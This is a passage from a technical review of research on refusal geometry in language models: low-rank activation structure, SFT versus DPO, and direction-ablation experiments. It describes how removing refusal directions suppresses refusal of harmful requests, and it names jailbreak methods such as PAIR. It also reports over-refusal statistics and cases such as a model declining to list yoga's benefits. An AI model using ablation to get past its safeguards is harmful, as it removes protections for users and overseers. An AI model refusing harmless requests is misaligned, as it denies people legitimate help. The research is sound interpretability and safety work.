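Part of this reversal follows from the gradient formula, because any unexpected target pushes the activation away from the expected opening. In the three-token example, where the model mostly expected "I", the gradient for "I" has a cosine of $-0.77$ with the gradient for "Sure" and $-0.52$ with the gradient for "Sorry", which also begins a refusal. The result for random English tokens fits this explanation, since those tokens do not comply with anything. The comparison shows that updates towards the usual refusal opening move along the refusal direction, but not whether this comes from refusing or from starting with "I".

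The stable ranks of the updates were close to those of the refusal residuals, at about 1 to 3. Labunets did not centre either matrix, and a long mean alone can make the stable rank low, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The mean clearly dominated the updates. At layer 7, their leading direction had an average cosine of 0.96 with their mean. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.56, so the refusal direction accounts for about 31% of its squared length.

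After Labunets centred them, the subspaces of the updates and the refusal residuals overlapped only partly. At layer 15, updates towards refusals overlapped with the residuals more than the two controls did, on every set of prompts. At layer 7, where the refusal direction has the most effect, the overlap was lower and depended more on the prompts than on the targets. So the updates reproduce the mean of the refusal residuals better than the variation around it.

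We would also expect this from the theory. If all the updates were equal, the harmful activations would shift together and their cloud would keep its shape, as with the push in the earlier example. But the target's embedding enters the gradient with weight $1 - p_r$, so prompts on which the model already assigns refusal a high probability get smaller updates. The other prompts can then catch up, which would narrow the harmful cloud along the shared direction instead of stretching it. Repeated openings can therefore explain why the change is concentrated and why the refusal residuals have a low rank, but they do not by themselves explain the dominant direction that Jain and colleagues found within the harmful class.

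The comparison is also limited in scope. Labunets used a finished model rather than checkpoints from training, and considered only the first token of each answer. The steps leave out the momentum and mixed batches of real training. The derivation covers supervised fine-tuning but not DPO, which this model also went through.

### Varying the openings

In a second test on the frozen model, Labunets varied the prompts, choosing sets of 80 that the model refused and whose paired responses in WildJailbreak had between 1 and 16 different first tokens. In the middle and late layers, the stable rank of the refusal residuals rose with the number of different first tokens, but it hardly changed in the early layers. The stable rank of the updates also rose, levelling off at 12 to 16 first tokens.

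The result for the residuals is hard to attribute to the openings, because a refusal residual depends on the model and the prompt, not on the response in the dataset. If the residuals varied more, the prompts must have differed more, perhaps because the dataset's writers answered different kinds of request in different ways. The model's own refusals were also much less varied than those in the dataset.

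Fine-tuning is a better test because it lets the openings change the model. Labunets took 40 chemistry questions that the model would normally answer and trained separate copies to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, divided as evenly as possible among the questions. By the lemma, the target matrices had stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. Labunets then compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. As the number of openings increased, the stable rank of the refusal residuals again rose, mostly in the middle and late layers, and removing one direction had less effect on refusal.

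Every copy was given the same questions, so the openings are the likely cause. But the residuals are uncentred. Varied openings push activations in different directions that partly cancel in the mean, so a shorter refusal direction could account for the higher stable rank. Centred ranks for the same five copies would show whether it does.

Repeated openings may be only one source of the concentration. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-2-7B-Chat by measuring gradients of the loss with respect to the weights over whole responses. They paired 200 harmful prompts with refusals and 200 benign prompts with the same refusals, so that both groups had identical targets. With this control, the gradients for the harmful prompts still had a low-rank structure, even after the researchers accounted for the mean gradient.

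The prompts, or how the model already handles them, must therefore contribute to the concentration along with the repeated openings. For example, harmful requests may resemble one another more than benign ones do. The experiment does not contradict the lemma, which concerns only the targets.

### Repetitive safety data and refusals of benign requests

A model that has learned one standard reply to harmful requests may also give it to harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. Researchers call this a false refusal, or over-refusal. The NeurIPS paper *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) links false refusals to both repetitive training data and the geometry of activations.

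The researchers first compared the text of about 100,000 responses from each of three safety datasets with that of 100,000 responses to ordinary requests. Token entropy is the entropy of the token frequencies, and the share of distinct 2-grams is the number of different pairs of neighbouring tokens divided by the total number of such pairs.

| Responses | Token entropy | Distinct 2-grams |
|---|---|---|
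| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 0.048 |
| Safety part of the Tülu 3 mixture | 10.05 | 0.103 |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 0.152 |
| Ordinary requests | 12.05 | 0.205 |

If the entropies are in bits, 9.18 corresponds to about 580 equally frequent tokens and 12.05 to about 4,200. All three safety datasets are less varied than the ordinary responses, but the abstract gives only the figures for WildJailbreak, the most repetitive of the three. These figures describe whole responses, so they do not determine how often the most common first token occurs, which the lemma requires.

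Liu and colleagues developed FlowLens to study the activations. It pools the activations at the last prompt token from all layers in one matrix, subtracts the overall mean and finds the directions of greatest variance. They estimated the data's intrinsic dimension at 2.98, so they concentrated on the third direction. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on sets of 100,000 examples, raising the share of safety data from 0 to 100%, and measured false refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

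False refusals rose from 63% without safety data to 84% when safety data made up 40% of the total and 97% when it made up all of it, with a dip in between. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety data concentrates variance in a few components and that this concentration causes the false refusals.

The published numbers do not establish the first half of that claim. For each share of safety data, the reported score is the cosine between that model's third direction and the third direction of the model trained without safety data. It fell from 1 with no safety data to 0.85 at 40% and 0.75 at 100%. The direction therefore turned, but it could have done so without accounting for any more of the variance. The score is also not an effective rank by any of the definitions above.

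Pooling the layers makes the result even harder to interpret. The average length of the activations grew about a hundredfold from the first layer to the last, so a late layer can contribute about 10,000 times as much variance as an early one. The leading directions may therefore mostly reflect differences between layers rather than between prompts.

The trend in false refusals is also ambiguous. The model refused 63% of the harmless questions before it had seen any safety data, so repeated refusals in that data cannot explain that rate. Because the total number of examples was fixed, adding safety data meant removing ordinary examples that teach the model to answer. A model trained only on safety data would probably refuse too much even if every refusal were worded differently.

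As a remedy, Liu and colleagues added a term to the training loss, the variance concentration loss. For the centred activations from a window of middle layers, with singular values $\sigma_j$, it is

$$L_{\text{VCL}} = -\,\frac{\sum_{j \le k} \sigma_j^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

This is the negative of the share of variance in the first $k$ directions. Values of 2 to 4 for $k$ worked well, with a window from 30% to 50% of the model's depth.

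The reported share of XSTest questions that the model answered rose from 51% to 86% in Llama-3.2-1B and from 56% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on the safety tests also rose, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within a point of its earlier value.

However, the printed formula conflicts with this explanation, because minimising the term during training increases the leading directions' share of the variance. The abstract calls the term a penalty on concentration, but the passage that defines it says it encourages concentration. If the code follows the printed formula, Liu and colleagues reduced false refusals by concentrating the variance further, so concentration as such cannot be the cause. If the code reverses the sign, the gains are consistent with their account. In either case, the results are stronger evidence that an extra constraint on the activations can reduce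 false refusals than that low effective rank causes them.

More direct evidence links fixed openings to false refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) edited the refusals in the training data but not the requests. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The response in each safety example was normally a refusal statement followed by the reasons for refusing. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on the harmless questions in XSTest and on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

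| Safety responses in training | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 2% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons, then refusal statement | 60% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% |

The polite opening expresses no refusal, yet adding it to the reasons caused a loss of 27 percentage points, compared with 32 for the standard refusal statement. A fixed opening therefore causes much of the loss regardless of its meaning. Varying the refusal statement recovered half of the loss. On a second set of harmful requests, the model trained only on reasons complied slightly more often, 6% of the time against 2%.

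Kim and Kim also found that the model trained with refusal statements had lower first-token entropy, both on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them. This fits the idea that both kinds of request trigger a single learned opening. Their experiment connects openings with false refusals, but they did not measure the rank of any activations, so it does not show whether low effective rank is part of the connection.

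Chen and colleagues offer a way in which concentrated gradients could do it. For a harmless request that looks risky, let $g'$ be the gradient of the loss on a refusal and $g$ the gradient of the loss on a helpful answer, both with respect to the weights. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient from harmful training examples. To first order, a training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples changes the log-probability of the refusal, relative to that of the helpful answer, by

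$$\eta\,(g' - g)^{\top}\bar g$$

If the harmful gradient lines up better with $g'$ than with $g$, training the model to refuse harmful requests also makes it more likely to refuse this harmless one. When the gradients from harmful examples all point in similar directions, they add up instead of cancelling, and $\bar g$ is large.

Chen and colleagues checked this in Gemma-7B-it and two Llama-2 chat models, using the ten leading directions of the harmful gradients. For 70 to 84% of the harmless requests, depending on the model and training epoch, the push towards refusal within these directions outweighed any effect outside them. The predicted changes had rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.37 with the changes that a real step produced, so the formula leaves much of the effect unexplained.

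They then removed these ten directions from the gradients of the harmless examples during training. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer started at 0.215. Ordinary fine-tuning on data that included risky-looking requests with helpful answers lowered it to $-0.093$, and also removing the directions lowered it to $-0.118$. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore accounted for over 90% of the improvement.

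## How the rank varies with layer and training method

The rank depends partly on the wording of refusals, but it also changes from layer to layer within a model and may depend on the training method. To compare methods, Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further with either supervised fine-tuning or DPO and measured the rank at every layer.

### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO in Llama 3.1 8B

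Half of the 2,600 training prompts were harmful. Some of these were plain requests, and the rest were requests that Pan and colleagues had disguised with jailbreaks such as PAIR, which has another model rewrite a request repeatedly until it gets through, and Flip, which reverses the order of the characters. The harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal. Both methods went through the data once, in batches of 24, so each made only about 108 updates.

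At each layer, Pan and colleagues fitted the linear map $W$ from the activations before fine-tuning to those after it, and computed the threshold rank of $W - I$. After supervised fine-tuning, the rank was 1 throughout the first ten layers, at every threshold they tried. It then rose to a peak around layer 20 and fell back to 1 at the last of the 32 layers. After DPO, the rank was still rising at the last layer.

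Pan and colleagues interpret the ranks in the early layers as a sign that safety training neither adds nor strengthens directions there. The threshold rank can't establish this because it doesn't measure the size of the change, which the sum of the squared singular values would show.

The fall in rank at the end is also ambiguous, because it does not necessarily mean that the smaller directions have disappeared by the last layer. Pan and colleagues report that the leading directions keep getting stronger after layer 15, and this alone could lower the rank. For example, suppose $W - I$ has one squared singular value of 10 and ten of 1. Reaching 80% of the total takes seven components. If the largest value grows to 100 and the others stay the same, one component is enough.

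The low ranks make it less likely that the fitting method favoured a small $W$. Such a method would leave at least 1,497 singular values of 1 or more in $W - I$. One component would then need a singular value of at least 39 to hold even half of the total, which is implausible after so few small updates.

A different problem remains possible. If Pan and colleagues fitted $W$ by gradient descent starting from the identity, the first step would change it in proportion to

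$$\sum_i (x_i' - x_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

When the old activations $x_i$ are all close to their mean, this matrix is close to rank 1, even if the shifts vary widely. A fit that stopped early would keep some of this low-rank structure.

### What could explain the contrast

Pan and colleagues conjecture that the rank keeps rising under DPO because its pairs of preferred and rejected responses lead to more varied outputs. They did not test this, and the two methods also differed in what the model learned to write.

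The main text describes supervised fine-tuning as training the model to generate refusals, but according to the appendix, the model learned to label harmful prompts "unsafe" and harmless ones "safe". DPO used full replies. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the refusals, and Hermes 3 70B, a less restricted model, wrote the helpful answers.

If the appendix is right, the labels could explain the rank of 1 at the last layer. Treat each label as one token, and suppose the model gives "safe" probability $p$ and "unsafe" the rest. By the gradient formula from the previous section, the gradient at the last layer is

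$$p\,(w_{\text{safe}} - w_{\text{unsafe}}) \quad\text{or}\quad -(1-p)\,(w_{\text{safe}} - w_{\text{unsafe}})$$

when the correct label is "unsafe" or "safe" respectively. All the gradients lie on one line, so their matrix has rank 1 however varied the prompts are. The middle layers still have to recognise many kinds of disguised request, which could be why the rank peaks there.

DPO also changed how the model answers harmless prompts, so some of its extra directions may have little to do with safety. Pan and colleagues measured the model's perplexity on the answers in Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, rose from 7.10 to 8.42 after DPO but fell to 6.59 after supervised fine-tuning.

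The model learned to refuse jailbreaks more slowly with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. With ten training examples of each jailbreak, the StrongREJECT score for PAIR was 0.14 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.42 after DPO, and 0.23 after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model learns more divergent directions with DPO, which makes a dominant one harder to learn. But learning to write whole replies may just take longer than learning two labels.

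A fairer comparison would use supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies from the DPO data. If the rank still fell to 1 at the last layer, the training method would probably explain the contrast, but if the rank kept rising, the difference in replies probably would.

The synthetic study by Jain and colleagues came closer to such a comparison, because all three methods taught the same answer to harmful inputs. One direction came to dominate under each method. This fits the idea that the target responses matter more than the method, but the evidence is indirect because Jain and colleagues measured the class covariance rather than $W - I$.

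### Differences between layers in Nakamura's data

Nakamura compared base models with their chat versions, using the uncentred alignment shift matrix with matched templates. The table gives the 95% threshold rank at three layers of each model and its average over all layers.

| Model | Layers | Ranks at those layers | Average over all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14, 16 and 18 of 32 | 19, 17 and 13 | 12 |
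| Gemma-2-9B | 19, 21 and 23 of 42 | 27, 24 and 23 | 17 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13, 18 and 24 of 28 | 5, 19 and 49 | 16 |

Qwen's rank rises almost tenfold between layers 13 and 24, although the models have similar average ranks. In Llama and Gemma, the rank falls over the layers shown. All three ranks shown for Llama are above its average, so its rank must be lower in other layers.

The opposite trends may partly reflect which layers the table covers. The Llama and Gemma layers are all between 44% and 56% of the way through the model, while the Qwen layers run from 46% to 86%. Llama and Gemma could also have high ranks in their late layers. But Qwen's rank already rises from 5 to 19 by layer 18, 64% of the way through, so its middle layers seem to behave differently.

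These matrices are uncentred, so Qwen's increase could also occur because the average shift is smaller relative to the spread in the later layers. Centred ranks for the same layers would show whether the spread itself changed.

The direction of the shift also varies between layers. The cosine between Qwen's difference-in-differences direction and the refusal direction averages 0.50 but reaches 0.80 in the best layer.

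### Successive stages of training in OLMo-2 1B

The developers of OLMo-2 1B released the model at several stages of training, so researchers can track how refusal changes between stages. Labunets compared the base model with the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and a first round of reinforcement learning, and with the final model. The reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, which the model earns for answers a program can check.

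Labunets took 60 harmful prompts from AdvBench and computed the refusal direction at every layer of each version. The base model rarely refused, and removing its direction made almost no difference. The later versions all refused nearly every prompt. Removing the direction reduced refusals in the version after supervised fine-tuning, and reduced them considerably more in the versions after DPO and reinforcement learning.

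From supervised fine-tuning onwards, the refusal directions had high cosine similarity with the final model's direction across layers. Their lengths and the stable ranks of the refusal residuals also stayed similar. Removing the refusal directions had a greater effect after DPO even though neither their orientation nor the stable rank of the residuals had changed markedly. However, Labunets only plots the ranks, and small differences could matter.

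This is consistent with the rising rank that Pan and colleagues found under DPO, because their rank describes the change that training made, while the stable rank of the refusal residuals describes the resulting model. A large component along the refusal direction could also hide many small new directions in the uncentred residuals.

The series can't show what any one stage contributed, because the stages differ in training data and number of updates as well as objective, and each starts from the result of the one before. DPO may have kept the refusal direction only because supervised fine-tuning had already produced it, and might have produced a different one if applied directly to the base model. Isolating the effect of DPO would require training copies of the same version of the model on the same prompts and responses, changing only the objective.

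### Comparing objectives from the same base models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, came closer to this by applying three training methods to the same base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The methods were ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). Like DPO, ORPO trains on preferred and rejected responses, but it does not use a frozen copy of the model.

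Refusal directions were computed from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning training. This is not very surprising, since ORPO's loss includes the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response.

To check stability, the researchers recomputed the directions on resampled prompts. The cosines were mostly around 0.9, though only 0.7 to 0.8 in Qwen's early layers. If two estimates each have a cosine of 0.9 with the same true direction and their errors are independent, their cosine with each other is about 0.81. In Gemma, the cosine between the supervised and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in the later layers, so some of the difference between the methods could be noise. But every method used the same prompts, so the errors were probably partly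 shared, which makes a real difference more likely.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the length of the refusal direction relative to the average length of the activations. In Qwen, this relative length peaked between layers 22 and 30 after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO. After reasoning training, it rose gradually through the model, as it did in Llama. In Gemma, ORPO's direction became longest in the late layers. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this comes from how ORPO's gradients interact with Gemma's representations, but call this an assumption.

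The gradual rise after reasoning training may partly reflect when the model decides whether to refuse. In Gemma and Qwen, the reasoning-trained model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the activations come from the end of the prompt, the model is about to start reasoning whether or not it will later refuse. This explanation works less well for Llama, which often answered plainly harmful requests without visible reasoning.

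None of these quantities is an effective rank. Nguyen and colleagues describe reasoning training as spreading the refusal-related magnitude across layers instead of concentrating it, but the magnitude could be equal in every layer and still lie along a single direction in each.

The relative length does put a loose upper limit on the stable rank of the refusal residuals. Call it $m$, and suppose all the activations at a layer have about the same length. The mean squared spread of the harmful activations cannot exceed their mean squared length, so the earlier bound becomes approximately

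$$\text{stable rank} \;\le\; 1 + \frac{1}{m^2}$$

The stable rank is at most about 5 if the refusal direction is half as long as a typical activation, and at most about 2 if they are equally long. This limit does not apply to the class covariance.

Besides their objectives, the three methods differed in how many prompts they used and how often the resulting models refused. ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other two used 20,000. In Llama, StrongREJECT attacks succeeded 34% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 7% after reasoning training and 1% after ORPO. A longer or differently oriented refusal direction could therefore reflect how thoroughly the model had learned to refuse. Labunets avoided this problem in the chemistry experiment by comparing models at similar refusal rates.

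### Which patterns recur

Several studies found that training changes the geometry of early layers less than that of later layers. Pan and colleagues found a rank of 1 in the early layers after supervised fine-tuning. In Labunets's experiments, varying the refusal openings mainly raised the stable rank in the middle and late layers. In the synthetic model of Jain and colleagues, the separation between harmful and benign inputs grew most in the deeper layers.

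The token position probably explains part of this pattern. Every prompt has the same token at the end of the chat template, so the activations there are identical before the first layer. Attention then adds information about the request layer by layer, so the early layers contain little variation for safety training to act on. Training on an unrelated task might also have a weak effect in the early layers, and measuring the rank by layer after such training would show how much of the pattern is specific to safety.

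Two studies of Llama 3.1 8B found different trends in the middle layers. Pan and colleagues found that the rank after supervised fine-tuning rose towards its peak near layer 20, while Nakamura found that it fell from 19 to 13 between layers 14 and 18. The studies compared different pairs of models and measured different matrices, so both trends could be correct, but there is no reason in these results to expect a common rank profile even within one architecture.

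The evidence for the contrast between supervised fine-tuning and DPO is even narrower. Pan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B with DPO, but they report ranks only for Llama 3.1 8B. The stability of the refusal direction across later stages was shown in only one model, OLMo-2 1B. The similarity between supervised fine-tuning and ORPO appeared in three models, but it is a similarity in the orientation of one direction. Pan and colleagues expect the effective rank to increase with model size and with more varied safety data, but their published rank curves cover only one model size.

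## Whether refusal depends on the few dominant directions

Showing what controls refusal requires an intervention, because a spectrum only describes how activations vary. In a direction removal test, researchers delete chosen directions from the activations and count how often the model still refuses, then repeat the test with random directions as a control.

### The single-direction result

The claim that one direction controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues. They tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and removing the refusal direction suppressed refusal in all of them. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

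Their results for Llama-2 qualify the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. They removed the direction from each model and gave it 159 harmful requests, with and without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request). The three Llama-2 models complied with 61 to 80% of the requests without a system prompt, but only 4 to 23% with the default one, which contains explicit safety guidelines. Qwen models complied with 75 to 84% in both conditions. The gap suggests that Llama-2 can still decline requests without this direction when its instructions call for it, although a model can also fail to comply without refusing.

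The experiment shows that removing one well-chosen direction can stop most refusals, but not whether removing other directions would work as well. It also does not show that refusal depends on high-variance directions, because the refusal direction need not be a leading direction of any spectrum.

### Order by variance and order by influence

Nakamura tested the leading singular directions of the uncentred alignment shift matrix, computed with matched templates. Before removal, the three chat models refused 96 to 99% of 100 harmful prompts. Removing the three leading directions from a band of middle layers left refusal at 0% in Gemma, 54% in Qwen and 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions left it at 94% or more in all three models.

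In Gemma, removing only the first direction ended almost all refusals. The table gives the percentage of prompts the other two models still refused as Nakamura removed more directions.

| Directions removed | Qwen, leading | Llama, leading | Llama, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 85% | 97% |
| 3 | 54% | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | 24% | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 6% | 66% | 96% |
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 87% |
| 50 | 1% | 3% | 95% |

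The effective rank did not predict how many directions Nakamura had to remove. Llama had the lowest average 95% threshold rank, 12, but needed the most directions removed, while Gemma had the highest, 17, and needed only one removed. These three models show that a lower rank does not guarantee that fewer directions control refusal, but they are too few to suggest that the relationship is generally reversed.

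Nakamura also removed Llama's leading directions one at a time. Removing the first lowered refusal from 97% to 84%. Removing the second barely changed it, at 99%, and removing the third, fourth or fifth lowered it to 94%. Directions that explained more variance therefore did not always have more influence on refusal.

A simple model explains how the two orders can differ. Suppose later layers compute a refusal score $w^{\top}x$ from an activation $x$, where $w$ is a fixed vector. Removing a direction $u$ of length one lowers the score by

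$$(w^{\top}u)\,(u^{\top}x)$$

How much removing a direction changes the refusal score depends on how strongly later layers respond to that direction and how far the activation extends along it. For example, suppose an activation extends 10 units along one direction and 2 along another, and the responses per unit are 0.1 and 3. Removing the first direction lowers the score by 1 and removing the second lowers it by 6, even though the activation's squared length along the first is 25 times larger.

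The singular values in Nakamura's test describe how far training moved the activations. Removing a direction deletes the chat model's entire activation component along it, including the part already present in the base model, so the singular values don't measure even the second factor exactly.

The formula also predicts that the effects of perpendicular directions add up, which did not happen in Llama. Removing the fourth or fifth direction alone lowered refusal slightly, but refusal was 80% with the first three directions removed and 92% with all five removed. Nakamura attributes this increase to the combination of the first direction with the inert second and a weak one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the second direction had already been removed when refusal was 80%. The later layers may respond non-linearly, or the increase may partly be chance, since the 95% intervals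 for the two rates (71 to 87% and 85 to 96%) just overlap.

The random control is also weaker than it looks, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average only 0.07% of an activation's squared length. The leading directions of the shift matrix probably contain much more, so removing them could disrupt a model even if they had nothing to do with refusal. A stricter control would remove directions that contain a similar share of the squared length but are unrelated to refusal. Llama's second direction comes close to this, and removing it did no harm.

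Disruption is a greater concern for Gemma. Nakamura counted refusals by matching 15 phrases, so incoherent text counted as compliance. A second language model checked 150 replies, but all were from Llama. Nakamura reports that it agreed with the phrase count every time, but also describes seven replies that contained a refusal phrase and still complied, which the phrase count should have wrongly marked as refusals.

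### Smaller directions with narrower effects

The directions beyond the first may still carry information that affects refusal. Pan and colleagues examined the leading directions of $W - I$, the fitted change in activations, in their fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. When they removed the dominant direction at layer 25, the model completely lost its ability to refuse.

To interpret the directions, Pan and colleagues measured how much each word of a prompt contributed to each one. At layer 14, the dominant direction responded mainly to harmful subject matter. The second responded to words that present a request as fiction or a hypothetical, and the fifth to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play requests. They then measured how much these directions contributed to the dominant direction at layer 25. The relevance was 0.52 for the dominant direction at layer 14, $-0.11$ for the second and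 0.09 for the fifth. The negative value for the second direction means that fictional framing counted slightly against refusal.

Removing the sixth direction at layer 14 had a much narrower effect. The model stopped refusing requests disguised by PAIR, one of the methods in its training data, but handled other kinds of request as before. This is good evidence that a small direction can matter for some prompts even when removing it barely changes an average over all prompts.

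Pan and colleagues also removed most of the smaller directions together, except those that correlated strongly with harmfulness. Although they left the dominant direction alone, refusal fell and the activations' positions along that direction changed. The smaller directions therefore seem to affect activations along the dominant one. However, the activations moved from the usual position for harmful prompts to one even farther from the position for benign prompts. Some of the drop in refusal may therefore come from putting the model in a state that neither kind of prompt normally produces.

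The same study offers evidence on whether a single vector can summarise refusal. At each layer, Pan and colleagues used each of the 100 leading directions of the change to predict whether the model would refuse. All were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, yet the best one predicted refusal almost as accurately as the refusal direction did. Choosing the best of 100 inflates the accuracy, but the best of the directions taken from the activations themselves, instead of from the change, failed to predict refusal.

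Pan and colleagues infer that the refusal direction is a sum of several features, which is geometrically possible. If 100 perpendicular directions each had a cosine of 0.1 with the refusal direction, together they would account for all of it, because the squared cosines would add up to 1.

Removing a direction that clearly relates to refusal can also strengthen refusal instead of weakening it. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) identifies a subspace for each of several categories of harmful request and removes it. Removing the subspaces for deceptive or policy-violating requests weakened refusal, but in Gemma-2, removing the ones for copyright or sexual content could strengthen it. The study suggests that these subspaces help the model make finer distinctions, and that without them it defaults to caution.

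### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the single-direction account in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched directly for directions that control refusal, rather than taking a difference of means. Adding a direction had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones.

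In seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the new directions were about as effective at controlling refusal as the difference of means and had fewer side effects. Removing the difference of means lowers scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The new directions reduced this loss by 40% on average. The difference of means therefore seems to include features that are not needed to control refusal.

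They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone with perpendicular basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length one is the set

$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

without the zero vector. In two dimensions it is a quarter of the plane, and in three it is one corner of space. Every direction in the cone should control refusal. The coefficients cannot be negative, because reversing a direction that promotes refusal would oppose it.

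Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests when they removed each one. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly. Performance declined more slowly in the larger Qwen 2.5 models, perhaps because their activations have more coordinates (5,120 in the 14B model versus 1,536 in the 1.5B).

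The dimension of a cone is not an effective rank. It counts perpendicular directions that influence refusal, whatever the variance along them.

A cone is also compatible with later layers responding to only one direction, $w$. Suppose that a harmful activation extends $a$ units along $w$ and nowhere else. Removing a direction whose cosine with $w$ is $c$ lowers the refusal score by $c^2a$. If $w$ runs through the centre of an $N$-dimensional cone, each basis vector has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with it, so removing one lowers the score by a fraction $1/N$. If losing half of the score is enough to stop a refusal, removing any direction in a two-dimensional cone will work. In this model, the basis vectors, which form the cone's edges, are its weakest directions, and they weaken as $N$ grows. Wollschläger and colleagues observed both patterns.

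Their later experiments are harder to explain in this way. They first found a direction perpendicular to the difference of means that also controlled refusal. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers, so perpendicular directions can still interact. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy it if, at every layer $l$,

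$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } \mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } \lambda}, \mu\big)$$

where the subscript marks the activation after removal of the other direction. Removing one direction must leave the expression of the other unchanged.

They found several directions that were nearly independent of one another and of the difference of means. Each new direction was less effective than the last, but clearly more effective than a random one. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together produced more compliance than removing the difference of means. Combining differences of means from several layers did not produce this increase.

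The experiment is strong evidence that directions other than the difference of means contribute to refusal, because directions independent of it should have had no effect if it were the only one that mattered. It is weaker evidence that these directions belong to separate mechanisms, because several independent signals could feed into one later decision. Wollschläger and colleagues produced the target refusals and harmful answers by intervening on the difference of means. They acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards these same targets, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

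### Different reasons for refusing

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the refusal directions for 11 categories, only some of which concern safety. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or unclear requests.

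Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a shared control knob, because adding any of them has much the same effect on how often the model refuses. The detailed results are for strong additions, where differences would be hard to see. In Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 92% of the benign ones. The directions also gave much the same trade-off between proper and false refusals at weaker strengths, where the comparison is more informative, although some took effect more gradually. The wording of the refusals varied, with some directions producing moral judgements and others producing confusion or reminders that the model is not human.

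Joad and colleagues got different results when they removed one direction. They took harmful prompts that each model had refused and counted how many it no longer refused after the removal.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety category | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

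The mixture is also a single direction, computed from prompts of every category. These results therefore suggest that a direction estimated from one narrow category may be a poor choice, not that one direction is never enough.

We can see why if each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, with all these parts perpendicular and equally long. Any two category directions then have a cosine of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues measured. Each direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared part, which accounts for half of its squared length. Averaging 11 such directions leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks each of the other parts to an eleventh of its length. The average therefore has a cosine of 0.96 with the shared part, which accounts for 92% of its squared length.

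Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while 30 to 50% of other refusals survived. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% figure for Gemma. It also differs sharply from Nakamura's result for the same Gemma model, where a direction from a different matrix ended almost all refusals.

To find out what the categories share, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A few features appeared in many kinds of refusal, while a larger number appeared in only one or a few. The features most associated with refusal could be combined to closely reproduce each category's direction, with cosines of 0.85 to 0.97. The 11 directions appear to be different mixtures of partly shared features. The analysis covers only the token just before the answer, so it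 could miss features that the model uses earlier to recognise a reason for refusing.

### Models in which one direction is not enough

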